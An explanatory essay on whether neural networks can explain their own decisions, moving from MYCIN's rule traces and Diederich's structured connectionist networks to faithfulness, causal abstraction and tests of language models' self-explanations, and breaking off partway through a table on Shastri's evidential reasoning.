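# Can neural networks explain their own decisions, and does explicit structure make explanation feasible?

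## What does it mean to ask a neural network for an explanation?

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through many simple elements. Engineers train these networks to recognise images, estimate a patient's risk of disease or, in language models, write text. No programmer writes down how the answer should follow from the input, so there is no obvious place to look for the reason behind an answer. In *Explanation and artificial neural networks* (1992), the computer scientist Joachim Diederich traced this difficulty to the way ordinary networks store what they have learned, and argued that explicitly coded relations make explanation possible. Judging his argument requires knowing how networks store what they learn and what earlier AI programs had led people to expect of an explanation.

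### Units, weights and representations

A neural network is made of connected units. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and passes it to other units. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers the next. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. For example, if activations of 1, 0 and 1 arrive over connections with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.6.

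A network's weights start at random values. A training program then feeds in examples, compares each output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In an unstructured network, the ordinary kind, nobody assigns a meaning to the units and connections between input and output, and training alone determines what they do.

Suppose a network has three units to distinguish a dog, a cat and a trout. In a localist representation, one unit, or a small fixed group, stands for one concept. The first unit is active for the dog, the second for the cat and the third for the trout, so a designer can label each unit with an animal's name. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. The dog might be on-on-off, the cat on-off-on and the trout off-on-on. Both codes distinguish the animals equally well,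 but in the distributed code, a person who sees that the second unit is active learns only that the animal is a dog or a trout, a class we have no word for. The first unit is active for both mammals, but a fourth animal could show that "mammal" is the wrong label.

### Explanation by replaying rules

Rule-based expert systems, a leading kind of applied AI in the 1970s and 1980s, gave specialist advice by applying if-then rules that people had written. One of them, MYCIN, came from Stanford; it diagnosed infectious diseases and recommended drugs. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify a bacterium it looked up the rules whose conclusions concern identity, took the conditions of those rules as new goals, and put a question to the doctor where it needed a fact that no rule could supply. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation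 in which three rules form a chain. In plain words:

- Rule 027 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen.
- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.
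- Rule 003: if the blood culture came from a sterile source, and the organism agrees with known members of its family on one further property, there is strong evidence (0.9) for each of those members as its identity.

In question 15 of the consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, it printed rule 037 in English and listed the three conditions it had already established separately from the one still open. A second WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning, and MYCIN explained that it needed the organism's family because rule 003 used it to identify the organism. HOW moved down the chain, so when the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited rule 027. The chain ended at facts the doctor had supplied, such as the gram stain, for which MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of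 the question.

MYCIN produced these answers with fairly simple machinery. Its rules were built from a library of 60 basic expressions, each with a template, so one procedure could translate any rule into English. During the consultation it also recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and why any rule had failed, in what was called the history tree. MYCIN also used this record to explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, rule 033, and reported that it had never tried the rule because the rule required a spherical organism and this one was a rod.

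The doctor read a translation of the rule that the program had executed, so the explanation was tied to the reasoning. The alternative at the time was canned text, English sentences that a programmer stored beside each part of the program for display on request. Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that a programmer can change the code without updating these sentences, so that they no longer describe what the program does.

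### What a trace leaves out

A trace of this kind also has gaps, which William Clancey found when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had assumed that rules good enough for diagnosis would be good enough for teaching. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, he reports that the explanations could do little for a student. His best-known example is the rule that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule base omits this reason because MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without it. When researchers asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians also very often could not, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively.

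Clancey also showed that MYCIN's rules did not record why each condition was there. One rule required that the patient be older than 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to spare the doctor a pointless question about a child's drinking, but the rule did not distinguish it from medical evidence. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the true answer to "Why did you consider this possibility before that one?" was often that its rule had a lower number.

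Swartout met a related problem in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that calculated doses of a heart drug. For a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, the program's trace showed that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The trace was accurate but mostly bookkeeping. Readers had to infer that the dose would go down, and the trace gave no reason for reducing it. Swartout compared the program to a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. A later, longer account, *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), reserved "justification" for an explanation of why a program's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field, as distinct from a description of its steps.

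Southwick (1991), in the review *Explaining reasoning*, sums up the trouble with the older method as "Shallow rules give shallow explanations." Later systems tried to supply what was missing. Swartout's XPLAIN automatically generated the dosing program from a store of medical facts and a store of general treatment principles, and recorded how it derived each step. When a user asked why it had asked for the potassium level, it could therefore answer that low potassium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia, and that it would lower the dose if potassium was low. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, represented its strategy explicitly. Southwick gives the example of a user who asks why a recent hospital stay matters and learns that the program is looking into the patient's medical history to make its information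 more complete.

These replies had a limited effect on practice. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, judged that most expert systems of their day explained themselves even worse than MYCIN had. The designers of REX, one of the systems they describe, treated explaining and reasoning as separate tasks because people who explain a solution do not recount every step and often bring in arguments they did not use to find it. Such an explanation may well read better than a trace, but it is no longer tied to the rules the system executed, as MYCIN's answers were, and that tie had made them trustworthy accounts of what MYCIN did.

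Clancey later thought less of justifications, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he calls them "post-hoc design rationales" that help a later reader see why somebody wrote a rule but do not prove the rule correct. So "Why did the program say this?" covers two requests, one for a trace of what the program did and one for a justification of why that was sensible. MYCIN could provide the trace but mostly failed to provide the justification.

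### Weights with no statement to replay

An unstructured network fails at an earlier stage of explanation than MYCIN did. According to Diederich, symbolic systems have an "explicit, declarative knowledge representation" and networks have none. Declarative knowledge consists of statements, such as "if the organism is a gram-negative rod, then…", that a person can read separately from the process that uses them. A network's knowledge consists of numeric weights spread over the whole system.

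Suppose an unstructured network were trained on the records of MYCIN's patients. A program could log every operation that led the network to "Enterobacteriaceae" for one of them. The log might show that unit 212 received 0.94 from unit 31 at a weight of 0.37, then 0.08 from unit 32 at a weight of −1.42, and so on for thousands of lines. This record would be more complete than the history tree, but its entries would be about unnamed units rather than things like a stain, a shape or a hospital stay. A doctor who wanted to check how the network handles tetracycline in children would also find no line about it, because whatever the network had learned about it would be spread across many weights that also serve other drugs and other patients.

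XPLAIN's remedy does not work for neural networks. Swartout could recover the reasons behind a program by recording how it was written, because general principles had guided the writing. A network's training history is a series of small changes to weights, each made because it lowered the error on some examples, so no one had a reason in mind for giving the connection from unit 31 to unit 212 a weight of 0.37.

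Diederich's remedy was to build the statements back in. He worked with connectionist semantic networks, which are localist networks whose units and links encode concepts, a hierarchy of kinds, and relations, and he added an explanation component that could answer a limited class of "how" questions. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue instead that neural networks are explainable, and that the special accounts of explanation devised for them duplicate existing accounts, and do so badly. The two positions may be less opposed than they sound, because Diederich denied only that a network comes in a form from which a user can get an explanation of its output, not that such an explanation exists.

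### Who explains, and what

*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) uses the psychologist Denis Hilton's definition of explanation, in which someone explains something to someone. This helps distinguish the different uses of the word. With neural networks, there is more than one possible explainer, thing to be explained, and audience, and much confusion comes from not specifying them.

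An explanation may come from an outside method rather than from the network itself. A researcher examines a trained network's weights, activations or responses to altered inputs, and produces a set of rules, a ranking of the inputs, or a diagram of the parts that mattered. Such an explanation is called post-hoc because it comes after training, from a procedure that plays no part in how the network decides.

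A language model can also generate its own explanation, called a self-explanation, when a user asks why it gave an answer. This resembles MYCIN's reply to WHY, but MYCIN looked up the rule it had executed and translated it into English. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the earlier answer. Swartout's objection to canned text, that it may not match what the program does, applies here too.

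An explanation can also be read off a structure that designers built in, which is what MYCIN offered and what Diederich wanted from networks. Certain parts stand for named concepts, relations or steps, and a conclusion is explained by naming the parts that contributed to it. This works only if the names are accurate. If training has made a unit labelled "fever" respond to something else as well, the explanation will still cite fever when that other thing activates the unit.

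People say "the network explains its decision" in all these cases, even when outside researchers produce the explanation. Success in one case is also weak evidence of success in the others. Researchers may be able to find out how a network reached an answer that the network itself can't explain, and a network may give a fluent report that nobody can confirm from the weights.

Explanations also differ in what they explain. Lacave and Diez distinguish explaining the reasoning, or how a system reached a particular result, from explaining the model, or what the system contains. MYCIN did both. A user could ask how it had concluded that a patient's culture came from a sterile source, or which organisms are generally expected in the throat. A doctor can't learn from a printout of all the rules which of them decided a case, and she learns little about the next patient from the trace of one case.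 The same is true of a network that screens loan applications. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her, while a regulator wants to know how the network treats applicants in general. A description that is right about the great majority of applicants may be wrong about her.

Expert-system research came to give great weight to the person who receives the explanation. One failing of simple traces, according to Southwick, was that they gave a novice and the system's designer the same answer. Lacave and Diez define explaining as presenting something so that the receiver understands it and finds that it meets his or her expectations. Their definition does not mention faithfulness, which is how true an explanation is to what produced the decision. With MYCIN, one could largely take faithfulness for granted. But an explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong. Clancey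 recalls that medical students long learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria as eating the glucose, and that they still found the idea useful after biological research had discredited it.

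## What makes an explanation faithful?

The medical students who pictured bacteria eating glucose were convinced by a false explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about software that processes human language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output.

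It is easy to produce an explanation that is convincing but not faithful. Engineers can attach a second component to a network and train it on explanations that people have written. The component learns to produce text that resembles a person's reasons, but nothing ensures that this text reflects the first network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistake that explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

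An explanation can be useful without being faithful. A hypothetical system might highlight words in a text as the reasons for a network's decision, but choose random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights don't show what the network used. People's opinions of an explanation don't measure faithfulness either, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's stamp on an X-ray, a faithful explanation has to cite the stamp, which most doctors would find implausible.

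Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. Researchers at the time mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property and used counterexamples to show that a method lacked it. Jacovi and Goldberg thought every method would fail such a test, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and for some inputs the two must differ. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be good enough for judging the tone of film reviews but useless for question answering. They left it to others to develop a measure of this.

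Their definition also doesn't specify what a model's "reasoning process" is, or when two models share one. In the papers they surveyed, they found an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They reported this assumption without endorsing it, and a counterexample needs only two very small networks.

### Two networks with the same answers

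Each network takes three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. Network 1 gives them weights of 2, 2 and 1 and outputs yes if the sum is above 2.5. Network 2 gives them weights of 1, 1 and 1 and outputs yes if the sum is above 1.5. The last two columns show what happens if both thresholds increase by 1.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Sum in network 1 | Sum in network 2 | Output of both | Network 1, threshold 3.5 | Network 2, threshold 2.5 |
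|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| c | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| a, or b | 2 | 1 | no | no | no |
| a and c, or b and c | 3 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| a and b | 4 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| all three | 5 | 3 | yes | yes | yes |

With the original thresholds, both networks compute "at least two of the three inputs are 1". The statement "a counted twice as much as c" is true only of network 1, but comparing outputs can't reveal this because the networks agree on all eight possible inputs. With the higher thresholds, network 1 still accepts a and b without c, while network 2 accepts only all three together, so the difference shows in their outputs.

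### Agreement of outputs

The simplest standard of faithfulness is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation, run as a model itself, gives the same output as the network. Fidelity suits explanations that a computer can execute, and it is commonly used to evaluate rules extracted from trained networks. For explanations in prose, evaluators can ask people to work out the network's decision from only the input and the explanation.

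The rule "at least two of three" has perfect fidelity to both networks. So fidelity can show that a rule correctly describes the outputs a network gives for its inputs, but not which of several possible computations produces them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. Both factors correlate with race, so a substitute model that used race could copy the predictions fairly accurately. It would then wrongly attribute a man's predicted arrest to his being black. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model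 that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin does not claim to know whether it does, only that the fitted model could not settle the question.

### Predicting other outputs

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a second standard, which is whether reading an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar inputs. Suppose a language model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age, and gives them different diagnoses. Age evidently mattered, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned it. The test compares how well an observer predicts the second diagnosis with and without the explanation of the first.

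The result depends heavily on which related inputs the tester picks. Mayne and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer then has to predict whether the model will judge that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation didn't need to include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, so a wrong guess is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. A tester who makes very small changes, varying one feature at a time, never finds out whether the explanation captured how features combine. Inserting random words often produces inputs that are irrelevant to the explanation or unlike anything in real data.

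The "at least two" rule lets an observer predict every output of both networks, so this standard doesn't separate them either. It can even count against a true statement, because whether a statement helps an observer predict depends on what else she knows. Suppose she has seen network 1 accept a with b, and must guess whether it will accept b with c. If she learns that a counts twice as much as c, she may reasonably guess no, and she will be wrong. The statement about the weights was accurate, but it misled her because she didn't know the threshold.

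Still, this is the standard that matters to many people who ask for explanations. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision is asking how the model's output depends on its inputs, and an explanation that lets her predict this correctly gives her what she needs.

### Agreement with the internal causes

The third standard compares the explanation with what happens inside the network, which raises the question of what counts as explaining an output. Erasmus and colleagues consider four accounts from the philosophy of science, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws and facts, showing that a statistical law made it probable, tracing the causal processes that led to it, or describing a mechanism of parts and their activities. They argue that all four apply to neural networks, however complex the network is, because a deduction from a thousand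 premises is still a deduction. By this reasoning, a complete log of a network's multiplications and additions explains its output, even though no one could take it in. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the same observation, that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. On their account, a simple algorithm in human terms is a faithful interpretation of those facts when each step of the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the step and changing the part have matching effects.

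An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, then adds z. The researcher looks for a location that might hold x + y, runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and records the activations there. She then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and, partway through, replaces the activations at that location with the recorded ones, a swap that Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. If the location holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and 15 would suggest that the location already held the total of all three numbers. If the algorithm and the network agree for every pair of inputs, and the location for z passes the same kind of test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

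A faithful explanation requires more than finding information in a network. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity off a network's activations, but a probe can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. Swapping the activations that encode the quantity has an effect only if the network uses it.

The 2021 paper also applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not every", and the researchers knew the step-by-step logic that had produced the correct answers. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test items right, and an older type of network got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly carried out this logic internally, but revealed no sign of it in the older network.

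Geiger and colleagues measure how faithful an explanation is by the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. If the two inputs in each swap are identical, the swap changes nothing and the measure is just how often the outputs agree. Fidelity is therefore a special case of the causal test, without the internal changes. For large language models, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction. This goes some way towards the graded measure that Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

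The method can work even when single units have no meanings. In another example, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. According to Geiger and colleagues, inspecting the weights of a network trained on this task does not reveal whether it works this way. But researchers were able to learn a rotation of the network's activations, a new set of axes that each mix many units, under which the algorithm was an abstraction of the network. So a distributed representation can contain the steps of an algorithm, although Diederich saw no statements in such representations for an explanation to use.

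Both of the small networks above have just one internal value, the sum. An algorithm that computes 2a + 2b + c and compares the result with 2.5 is an abstraction of network 1, which does exactly that. It can't be an abstraction of network 2, where the sum is 2 both when only a and b are 1 and when only a and c are 1. The algorithm computes 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, and no translation can turn the same internal value into both. The causal standard therefore rules out "a counted twice as much as c" as an explanation of network 2, which agreement of outputs could not do.

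However, an algorithm that counts the inputs equal to 1 passes the test for both networks. In network 1, sums of 1 and 2 correspond to a count of one, 3 and 4 to a count of two, and 5 to a count of three, and the algorithm and the network agree after every swap of sums. The count is a true but coarser description of network 1. It fails only under a different intervention, raising the threshold, because someone who believed that the network counts would wrongly expect it to require all three inputs to be 1. Whether an explanation agrees with the internal causes therefore depends on which interventions the tester tries.

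### When more than one explanation passes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives another example in which the result depends on the choice of test. An input X is copied to two internal units, A and B, and the output is on if either unit is on. Someone might explain the output by A alone, by B alone, or by both. All three explanations reproduce every output, and preferring the smallest gives no reason to choose A over B. Switching on one unit at a time distinguishes them. If X is off and an experimenter switches on B, the output comes on, which couldn't happen if it depended on A alone. Switching on A rules out B alone in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units is left.

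Finer interventions do not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small trained networks in which many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. These explanations met strict causal criteria but were incompatible, attributing different algorithms to the network or placing the same algorithm in different parts of it. "Network 1 counts its inputs" and "network 1 computes a weighted sum" are both true because one is a coarser version of the other, but rival algorithms at the same level of detail are harder to reconcile.

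Causal abstraction needs a translation between the network's activations and the values in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. A researcher would then always find the algorithm she was looking for. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, because they hypothesize that networks encode information linearly, roughly as directions in activation space.

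Some evidence supports that hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causally active variable that way. Geiger and colleagues would rather keep linearity out of the theory and use experiments to determine which way of dividing up a network is right. The proof by Sutter and colleagues makes this hard, because experiments can't single out the right division if every candidate passes. Some limit on the translation has to come from an independent view of how networks encode information.

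These results also bear on whether a network's output has a single correct explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks through their internal workings. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. Erasmus and colleagues are wary of relying on explanations that exist whether or not anybody gives them, because every network would then be explainable simply because it exists, while people who call for explainable AI want something a person can state. Researchers have not agreed on how to decide between rival explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they describe its standards as still evolving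 and point to recent demands that its claims be falsifiable and reproducible.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues against explaining opaque models with a second, simpler model in general. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know which cases are wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

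The claim that simplification must bring errors is too strong. "At least two of three" leaves out the weights of network 1 and still gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues were not replying to Rudin, but their theory covers abstractions that lose detail and remain accurate. One of their examples is bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. Dropping the comparisons and then the intermediate lists from the description leaves only the statement that the output is the input in sorted order, which is true for every list. The same point weakens Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that lost information must lead to divergence on some inputs.

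Rudin could accept the example and say that anyone who has such a rule should use it instead of the network. For many decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, this is good advice. She reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%.

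But her argument concerns explanations meant to replace the whole model, and many aren't. "Network 1 accepted this case because a and b were both 1, which is enough whatever c is" is completely true, even though it couldn't replace the network. An account of one internal step in a language model can likewise be true without being a substitute for the model. Nobody has a short list of rules that could replace a language model, so the advice to use the rules instead doesn't apply there.

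Rudin's point about the 10% is stronger. Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness by region partly answers it, since a user can rely on an explanation method for some inputs if she knows where it fails. If she knows only that it averages 90%, Rudin is right that she can't trust any particular explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting Rudin's position at face value. A claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be tested with the same methods as any other explanation. Attention mechanisms, which assign weights to the words of an input, were considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

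### Can tests of behaviour measure faithfulness?

Most tests of a language model's self-explanations change the input, or the model's written reasoning, and measure the effect on the output. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether the model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, but the tests don't examine the process it refers to. A model could be trained to give answers and explanations that agree even if it produced them through separate pathways that share no parameters. They compare the tester to a policeman questioning a suspect, whose story may have held up only because the policeman has not yet asked the question that would reveal an inconsistency.

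They supported the argument by running existing tests on the same eleven open models of the time, with 100 questions from each of five tasks. The results disagreed widely. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the share of explanations judged faithful on a single task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Part of that gap could be real, because the lower figure comes from a test of reasoning written before the answer and the higher from a test of explanations written after it. But the tests of reasoning before the answer alone ranged from 1% to 58%.

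GPT-2, a small, older model, shows how this can happen. On the same task, it scored 100% on a test that planted a misleading hint and 0% on a test that cut its reasoning short, because neither change affected its answers. In the first test, the hint had no influence for the explanation to conceal. In the second, an unchanged answer counted as a sign that the model had ignored its own reasoning. Neither score reveals much about why GPT-2 answered as it did.

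Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They think it comes closer to the model's workings, but they still consider it another measure of self-consistency.

Their evidence shows that a high score on one of these behavioural tests is weak support for faithfulness. A clear failure still counts against an explanation, because they treat self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, provided that the model detected the change and the change did not shift its focus to something else.

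Worrying about separate pathways also conflates where an explanation comes from with whether it is true. A researcher's explanation of a network can be faithful even though it shares no parameters with the network. Likewise, a language model's explanation would meet Jacovi and Goldberg's definition if it accurately described the criteria behind the model's answer, even if a separate pathway had produced it. The separation removes one reason to expect the explanation to match those criteria, but testers can still check whether it does.

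The prediction standard of Mayne and colleagues makes this a little harder to fake. A story that merely sounds coherent with the answer doesn't help an observer predict new answers, unless it happens to contain information about how the model decides. But the standard still tests only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish networks 1 and 2. Looking inside the model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the rival explanations pass internal tests. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that even with access to a model's workings, it is unclear how much the parameters behind the answer and those behind the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

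How much a model's behaviour can establish about an explanation depends on what the explanation describes. Many explanations describe how the output depends on the input, and these can be tested without looking inside the network, because changing an input is itself an intervention. If a model's explanation implies that a patient's age made no difference, but changing only the age reverses the diagnosis, the explanation is wrong. Testing a claim about the steps between input and output, such as "a counted twice as much as c", requires an intervention on the network itself.

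## How did connectionist semantic networks explain their conclusions?

A claim about a network's internal steps is easier to check if designers decided in advance what those steps would be. Diederich (1989) relied on structured networks of this kind in *Explanation and Connectionism* and argued that they have an advantage while they are still working out an answer. They work by spreading activation, in which active units pass activation along their links to related units. Someone who stops a structured network halfway might find that "penguin" and "bird" are active, rather than a set of unnamed units. According to Diederich, every intermediate state of such a network has a meaning and can therefore be used in an explanation.

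He followed this paper with *An Explanation Component for a Connectionist Inference System* (1990), and the 1992 journal article described a component in detail. Diederich claimed only that the component gives "meaningful responses to a limited class of 'How' questions". How much such a component can report depends on how the network stores facts and handles conflicts between them.

### A unit for each fact

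Feldman and Ballard introduced a general connectionist model in 1982. Lokendra Shastri, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania whose work Diederich cited, used its units to build semantic networks. Shastri's *A Connectionist Encoding of Semantic Networks* (1987) describes these units as doing more than computing a simple weighted sum. Each unit is either active or inert and has an activation between 0 and 1. Its incoming links arrive at separate sites, and each site combines its own inputs first. A designer can therefore make a unit multiply certain inputs, or switch on only when every input at one site is present.

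Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, gives a simplified example, adapted from Shastri, of a system that orders wine to suit a meal. One unit stands for "ham", one for the property "has taste" and one for "salty". A fourth unit binds these three to represent the fact that ham tastes salty, and it switches on when any two of them are active. To find out how ham tastes, the system activates "ham" and "has taste". Only this binding unit receives two inputs, so it switches on and activates "salty". The unit for the fact that ham is pink receives one input, from "ham", and stays off. The same units work in reverse, so activating "salty" and "pink" leads to "ham".

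Binding units make the relations between named concepts explicit. If "ham", "pea", "salty" and "sweet" were all active in a network without binding units, an observer couldn't tell which food had which taste. An active binding unit shows which food and taste go together. In a later debate about what the parts of connectionist models represent, Goldsmith (1998) singled out localist models as relatively transparent in this respect.

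Feldman valued such a model because "everything is quite explicit" in it, which makes it easy to state and test. He also reported that many scientists rejected these models for the same reason. A designer can build any theory into a network, so researchers may learn nothing about intelligence in general from one that works.

Spreading activation makes many concepts active at once, which gives designers another reason to choose localist units. In the three-unit distributed code for animals described earlier, all three units are on when the dog and the cat are active together, but they are also all on when the dog and the trout are active together. Feldman calls this kind of confusion cross-talk and considers it the fundamental problem of shared codes. He argues that a system can avoid cross-talk by handling one concept at a time, but then loses the parallel processing that made spreading activation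 attractive.

### Inheriting a property

The kinds in a semantic network form a hierarchy, so a concept can inherit properties from the kinds above it. If a network has no information about how a particular animal moves, it can use information about the animal's species or, if that is missing too, about a wider class.

This invented example follows the rules of Shastri's network. Opus is a penguin, and penguins are birds. The designer has entered figures for 100 birds, of which 90 move mainly by flying and 10 by swimming. Eight of the swimmers are penguins, and no penguin flies. A user asks how Opus moves.

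1. The query activates the units for Opus and for the property "moves by", as well as an "inherit" unit, which marks this as a question about a property.
2. Activation passes up the hierarchy from Opus to penguin, and from penguin to bird.
3. A binding unit switches on only when it has input from its concept, from the property and from the "inherit" unit. Four of them meet this condition: penguin–swimming, penguin–flying, bird–swimming and bird–flying.
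4. Each penguin unit sends activation to the matching bird unit over a link whose weight is a proportion. Eight of the ten swimming birds are penguins, so one weight is 0.8. None of the 90 flying birds is a penguin, so the other is 0.
5. The bird units pass on what they receive, with weights in the ratio of 10 swimmers to 90 fliers. Support for swimming is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and support for flying is 0 × 90 = 0.

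The figures for birds cancel out and leave those for penguins, 8 and 0. The more specific information determines the conclusion without a separate rule giving it priority.

A program could explain the answer by tracing the support for swimming back along the links to Opus and putting the concepts along the way into a sentence: "Opus swims because Opus is a penguin and penguins swim." (This sentence is an illustration, not output from Diederich's component.) If the designer rebuilds the network without figures for how penguins move, it uses the figures for birds and the answer changes to flying. This intervention shows that the original answer depended on the fact in the explanation.

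Shastri simulated a case with two layers of exceptions. Most molluscs have shells, most cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) don't, and the nautilus is a cephalopod that does. When he queried the outer covering of each, the support for a shell versus bare skin was 1.00 to 0.43 for molluscs, 0.25 to 1.00 for cephalopods and 1.00 to 0.00 for the nautilus. The number of steps needed to find an answer depends on the depth of the hierarchy rather than on how many facts the network holds.

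A single weight also has a meaning in a connectionist semantic network, unlike in an unstructured network. In the Opus example, the weight of 0.8 means that eight of the ten swimming birds are penguins.

### Weighing conflicting evidence

A concept can also inherit conflicting properties from two kinds. In Shastri's main example, Dick is a Quaker and a Republican. Most Quakers in the network are pacifists, most Republicans are not, and neither group is more specific than the other.

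Scott Fahlman's NETL (1979) was the first attempt to run a semantic network on many simple processors in parallel. A central controller directed the units as they passed discrete markers to one another. Shastri points out that with multiple hierarchies, NETL's conclusions were sensitive to timing. Sometimes a faithful explanation would have been that one marker arrived before another, which is no more useful than learning that MYCIN tried a rule first because it had a lower number. Shastri and Feldman's *Evidential Reasoning in Semantic Networks* proposed a rule for combining evidence that gives the same result regardless of the order in which the evidence arrives.

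The rule uses counts. Shastri's demonstration network holds figures for 200 people, and one of his test cases is Rick, a Mormon Republican. The network has no figures for Mormons' beliefs, so Rick inherits the figures for Christians.

| Group | Pacifists | Non-pacifists | Pacifists for each non-pacifist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All persons | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| Christians | 24 | 36 | 0.67 |
| Republicans | 16 | 64 | 0.25 |
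| Christian Republicans (estimate) | 6.4 | 16.5 | 0.39 |

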